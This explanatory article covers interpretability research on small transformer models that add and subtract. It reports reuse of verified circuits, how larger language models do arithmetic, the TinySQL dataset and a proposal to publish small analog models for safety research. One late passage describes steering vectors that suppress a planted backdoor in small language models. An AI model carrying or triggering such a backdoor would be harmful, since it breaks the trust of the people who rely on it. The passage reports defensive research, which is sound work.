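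Quirke and colleagues report that patching confirmed the resolved carry in four of the 27 models, and that earlier work had not confirmed this step. That weakens the 2024 declaration, because the resolved carry lets the deeper models succeed where the one-layer model fails. Without testing it, they had a plausible algorithm that fitted their observations, partly because they had adjusted it to fit. That doesn't meet the first condition of their own standard. The accuracy results still stand, and the new tests make it more likely that the 2024 account was broadly correct. For the other 23 models, though, the evidence for the resolved carry is less direct.

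Some of that evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a value from a model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Many of the configurations were also trained with only one random seed, so it is hard to separate the effect of a model's size from chance variation between training runs.

The algorithm works for numbers of any length, and a 10-digit model in the 2024 paper made no errors in a million questions. But the 14- and 15-digit models in the 2026 revision fall short of the accuracy threshold. The cause may be too little training, too few examples of rare cascades, or the limits of a small network.

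## Reusing an addition model for subtraction, and what this offers safety

A model that adds perfectly has little practical use by itself, because a calculator does the same. Quirke, Neo and Barez had a broader aim, which they put in the title of their 2024 paper: "the Reuse of Verified Circuits". Researchers would have less of a larger model to check if it reused a circuit they already understood. Quirke, Neo and Barez tested this idea on subtraction.

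### Borrowing instead of carrying

In 7224 − 3225, the units column has to borrow from the tens. The tens digits are equal, so that column can lend only by borrowing from the hundreds, where the digits are also equal. The chain ends at the thousands, where 7 is larger than 3.

Quirke and colleagues handle such chains with an algorithm that has the same structure as the one for addition. A column's base difference is its first digit minus its second, modulo 10. A three-way label records whether the column has to borrow. The label is 1 if the first digit is smaller, 0 if it is larger, and U if the digits are equal, because the column then borrows only if the one to its right does. Equal digits thus correspond to digits that sum to 9 in addition. The algorithm resolves each U by replacing it with the result from the column to its right. It then computes each answer digit by subtracting the borrow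 of the column to the right from the base difference.

| Column | Digits | Base difference | Three-way label | Resolved borrow | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 − 5 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Tens | 2 − 2 | 0 | U | 1, copied from the units | 9 |
| Hundreds | 2 − 2 | 0 | U | 1, copied from the tens | 9 |
| Thousands | 7 − 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If the first number is 7225 instead, the units digits are equal too, so no column borrows and the answer is 4000 rather than 3999. Pairs of equal digits are as common as pairs that sum to 9, so long borrows are as rare in random questions as long carries.

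Negative answers have no counterpart in addition. If the highest column has to borrow, the first number is smaller and the answer is negative, as in 325 − 329. The base differences and borrows would give 996, which is 1,000 too high. The algorithm instead subtracts the first number's digits from the second's, which gives the correct −004. The model writes the sign before any digits, so it has to resolve the whole chain of borrows before its first output. Later positions can then read the sign from the sequence.

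Subtraction was harder to learn than addition. Early models did worse on negative answers and wrote −000000 when the two numbers were equal. Equal numbers make up one in a million random 6-digit questions, and Quirke and colleagues raised their share of the training data to 0.6%. Even so, only two of the seven subtraction-only models met the accuracy threshold. Two 6-digit models that differed only in random seed made 2 and 3,889 errors per million.

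### Inserting the addition model

For the reuse experiment, Quirke and colleagues took an accurate addition model with two layers and three heads per layer. They copied its weights into the first two layers and first three heads of an untrained model with three layers and four heads, because they expected early placement to make reuse most likely. They then trained the whole model on 80% subtraction and 20% addition, with additional hard cases of both. Most of these models quickly became accurate at both operations.

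One sample model used 96 nodes, and 48 of them came from the addition model. The last column follows from the other two:

| Type of question | Nodes used | Inserted nodes used | New nodes used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 61 | 42 | 19 |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 53 | 29 | 24 |

The counts for the inserted nodes add up to 111, so at least 15 of the 48 must serve all three types of question. Researchers call a node that does several sub-tasks polysemantic. Nodes that originally did only base add typically learned to compute both kinds of difference too. Given the digits 7 and 4, such a node would supply, modulo 10, 1 for 7 + 4, 3 for 7 − 4 and 7 for 4 − 7. All three calculations use the same two digits in the same place, and the attention heads were already bringing them together.

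Other heads read the operator and the answer's sign, and the last layer outputs the matching result. In one 6-digit model, Quirke and colleagues patched the entire internal state that controls this choice. The model then answered subtraction questions with the correct addition digit 96% of the time. They found no single direction in that state that could switch the model between addition and subtraction.

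Quirke and colleagues describe the model as adapting its addition circuits "rather than growing new subtraction circuits". The node counts only partly support this. Of the 70 nodes that serve positive-answer subtraction, 30 are new. Addition now uses 19 new nodes and no longer uses 6 of the inserted ones.

### Does reuse make verification easier?

In the 2024 version, Quirke and colleagues argued that reusing the addition model makes the larger model easier to verify. That depends on how much of the original circuit survives training. They tried to preserve it by copying the addition weights back in every 100 training steps, which they call freezing. When they restored only the attention heads, a 6-digit model made 3 addition errors and 8 subtraction errors per million questions. When they also restored the MLP layers, another 6-digit model made 17 addition errors and 3,120 subtraction errors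 per million.

They conclude that the inserted weights need freedom to adapt. The figures suggest that the MLP layers need this freedom most. A head that brings two digits together can serve any operation, while an MLP has to produce a new result for each pair. But each figure comes from a single run, and the two models had different numbers of heads. The 17 addition errors show that an accurate circuit can lose some accuracy when the network around it changes.

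Models that started from random weights also learned both operations and also shared nodes between them. For the sizes that allow a comparison, these are the errors per million questions, with addition and subtraction errors added together:

| Digits | Trained from scratch | Started from an addition model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0 to 5 (six models) |
| 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 8 | 7 | 1,246 |
| 9 | 34 | 5 |
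| 10 | 297 | 13 |
| 11 | 13 | 12,186 |

The runs differ in seed, length and sometimes shape, so no single row is strong evidence, but neither method has a consistent advantage. The 11-digit model that started from an addition model did worst, and 11,066 of its errors were in addition, which the original model had already mastered.

The 2024 version did not declare any mixed model known-good, and the 2026 revision shows how easily a map of such a model can be incomplete. When Quirke and colleagues kept only the mapped nodes of a 6-digit mixed model, it retained 89% of its accuracy on addition, but only about 50% on subtraction with positive answers and 37% on subtraction with negative ones. It still got the sign right every time, and its errors were in particular digits.

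The map had left out last-layer attention heads that deliver the borrow to those digits. These heads compensate for one another, so ablating them one at a time had almost no effect, and the search missed them. Restoring roughly ten nodes brought subtraction back to at least 94%, while adding ten random nodes barely helped. The researchers still don't know where the model resolves the borrow before these heads deliver it.

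The mixed model also starts to estimate the answer's sign at the first token, when it has seen only one digit. The exact algorithm doesn't include this step. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the model treats an opening 8 or 9 as a hint that the answer will be positive. The hint is sometimes wrong and works against high accuracy, and knowing the addition circuit would not have revealed that the model uses it.

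The experiment demonstrates reuse, but it doesn't show that reuse saves work. A fair test would compare the effort of verifying an inserted model with that of verifying one trained from scratch, but Quirke and colleagues don't report this comparison.

### The case for safety

Quirke and Barez presented their 2023 study as part of a larger effort to make the decisions of complex models transparent. Their one-layer model shows the benefit, since anyone who knows its algorithm can predict, before using the model, which rare sums it will get wrong.

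But testing can also find such failures. Quirke and colleagues say they looked at which questions their early models got wrong before they worked out the algorithm. Interpretability would add the most where nobody knows which cases are hard, and we can't test that with arithmetic.

In 2024, Quirke, Neo and Barez proposed that developers could insert small, verified components into language models, and that small teams could contribute these components without having to train a large model. Their own experiment suggests that the main obstacle is further training. Developers who let it change a component have to verify that component again, but freezing the component may make the rest of the model learn less well. Each component also needs a task with an exact specification, and for such tasks a language model can often run ordinary software instead.

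The 2026 revision is more cautious. It says larger models could "in principle" adopt the same mechanisms with suitable training and data, but notes that the most advanced language models add by different means, and states, "we make no transfer claim".

### How large language models add

Their example is Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. According to a 2025 analysis, it adds by combining memorised lookup tables with an estimate of the answer's size. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates a total near 92. Another looks up that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. The lookup resembles base add, but Haiku uses the rough estimate where Quirke's models use carries.

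Other language models use the circular representations that Nanda and colleagues found in modular addition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The model uses one base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and 24-hour times, built from circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. This supports the general idea of reuse, since a large model learned to share one mechanism across tasks without anyone inserting it, although the mechanism differs from the one that Quirke and colleagues mapped.

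Carries may also work differently. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, adds three 10-digit numbers. They propose that it estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry. The potential for a column is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the sum for the column after that divided by 100, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

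In this account, errors occur when noise pushes the estimate across a whole number. This would make cascades hard when adding two numbers. The potential for the leading digit is 0.999 in 444 + 555 and exactly 1 in 445 + 555, and each further pair of digits that sums to 9 makes the gap ten times smaller. Three-way labels avoid this problem because U stays distinct from 0 and 1 however long the chain is.

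Wen and colleagues found that the model's final-layer activity changes smoothly with the potential, and that checking two decoded quantities against each other corrected many wrong answers. These results support the view that the information is present, but they don't establish that the model computes carries this way. Quirke's models may not be entirely different, since the internal difference between "carry" and "no carry" shrinks in the larger ones, which Quirke and colleagues consider consistent with a code based on place value.

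The errors of language models from 2025 partly fit this picture. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several of them pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Many errors were "close carries", in which a model carried from a column that summed to 9 or failed to carry from one that summed to 10. Others came from misaligned numbers, a problem that does not arise in Quirke's models because they use one token per digit and numbers of fixed length. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three and was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three.

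Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short Python script to do the sum. For addition, at least, developers can make a model reliable more easily by letting it run code than by inserting a verified circuit.

### From small models to large ones

Quirke's later work tries to narrow the gap between toy models and real ones. *TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for turning English requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. For example, "Show me the salary from employees" becomes SELECT salary FROM employees. Like addition, the task has a definite right answer, but it also requires some understanding of language. The dataset has five levels of difficulty, and some versions replace table and column names with synonyms so that a model can't simply copy them.

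Harrasse and colleagues trained models with 33 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters and looked for the parts that each one needs. In the smallest, keeping only selected attention heads recovered between 75% and 98% of accuracy, depending on the task. The same method recovered only 5–10% in the larger two, although both are much smaller than a modern chatbot. For those models, the researchers had to keep entire layers, 14 of 24 in the middle model and 14 of 16 in the largest, which reveals little about where the computation happens.

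A policy proposal from Martian, where Quirke works, assumes that findings from small models can still apply to large ones. In *Position* (2025), Upadhyay, Bandi, Quirke and a fourth author argue that the law should require any lab that releases a frontier model (one of the most advanced) to release a small "analog" of it as well. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% of the large model's parameters. The lab would train it on the same data, distil it from the large model (train it to imitate that model's outputs), and publish its weights under an open licence within one to three months of the large model's release. Outside researchers could then look for safety problems and fixes in the analog, and the lab could apply what they found to the original.

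Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost $92,759, about 0.1% of a frontier training budget. Most of that, $70,053, is for training from scratch. The estimate looks low. They acknowledge that training cost grows in proportion to model size when the data stay the same, which would put the analog at 0.5% to 5% of the original's training cost, or $500,000 to $5 million for a $100 million training run. They answer that the lab can share data and infrastructure between the two models, but sharing those doesn't reduce the computation needed to train the analog. Even $5 million would be a modest expense for a frontier lab.

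Whether findings transfer between models matters more than the price. The main evidence comes from steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Oozeer, another of the four authors, and colleagues found a vector that suppressed a planted backdoor in a 0.5-billion-parameter model. They translated it for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and the backdoor's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 5%. Lee and colleagues moved vectors from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where they had similar effects to vectors made for that model.

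These jumps in size are at most eightfold, but the proposal needs findings to transfer across a 20- to 200-fold gap. Upadhyay and colleagues also argue that networks develop increasingly similar internal representations as they grow, which would help findings transfer. They concede that large models may behave in ways that small ones don't, and that research on transfer is at an early stage.

The proposal is consistent with the arithmetic paper, which doesn't claim that its findings transfer to language models. An analog would share training data with the large model and learn from its outputs, while Quirke's adders have no such connection to any language model. But the arithmetic results suggest that researchers would have to locate a mechanism again in each model, because even small adders with the same sub-tasks vary in which heads perform them.

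Upadhyay and colleagues respond to several other objections. They rely on the size cap and the delay to protect trade secrets and revenue, and they cite Meta's open Llama models as a precedent for releasing models openly without losing business. They would require a security evaluation before release to limit misuse. They accept that the mandate could draw attention away from other safety rules, and recommend adding it to those rules.

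A lab or regulator that wanted to act on findings from analogs would also need to know which findings to trust. Lan and colleagues, again including Quirke, describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism, and a third that later showed both were partly right. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that don't fit into papers, and use them to develop shared guidelines for testing claims.

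The platform would also track each claim's assumptions and warn the claim's followers if one failed. This could help with claims like Quirke's own 2024 known-good declaration, which relied on the still unconfirmed resolved carry.

Lan and colleagues consider the objection that a method for steering a model needs no further audit if it works. They reply that someone still has to define what "works" means and check that the benchmark resembles real use. They also respond to the worry that standards would stifle a young field, saying that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. The platform is still a proposal, and they acknowledge that it depends on active users, whom they have yet to recruit.
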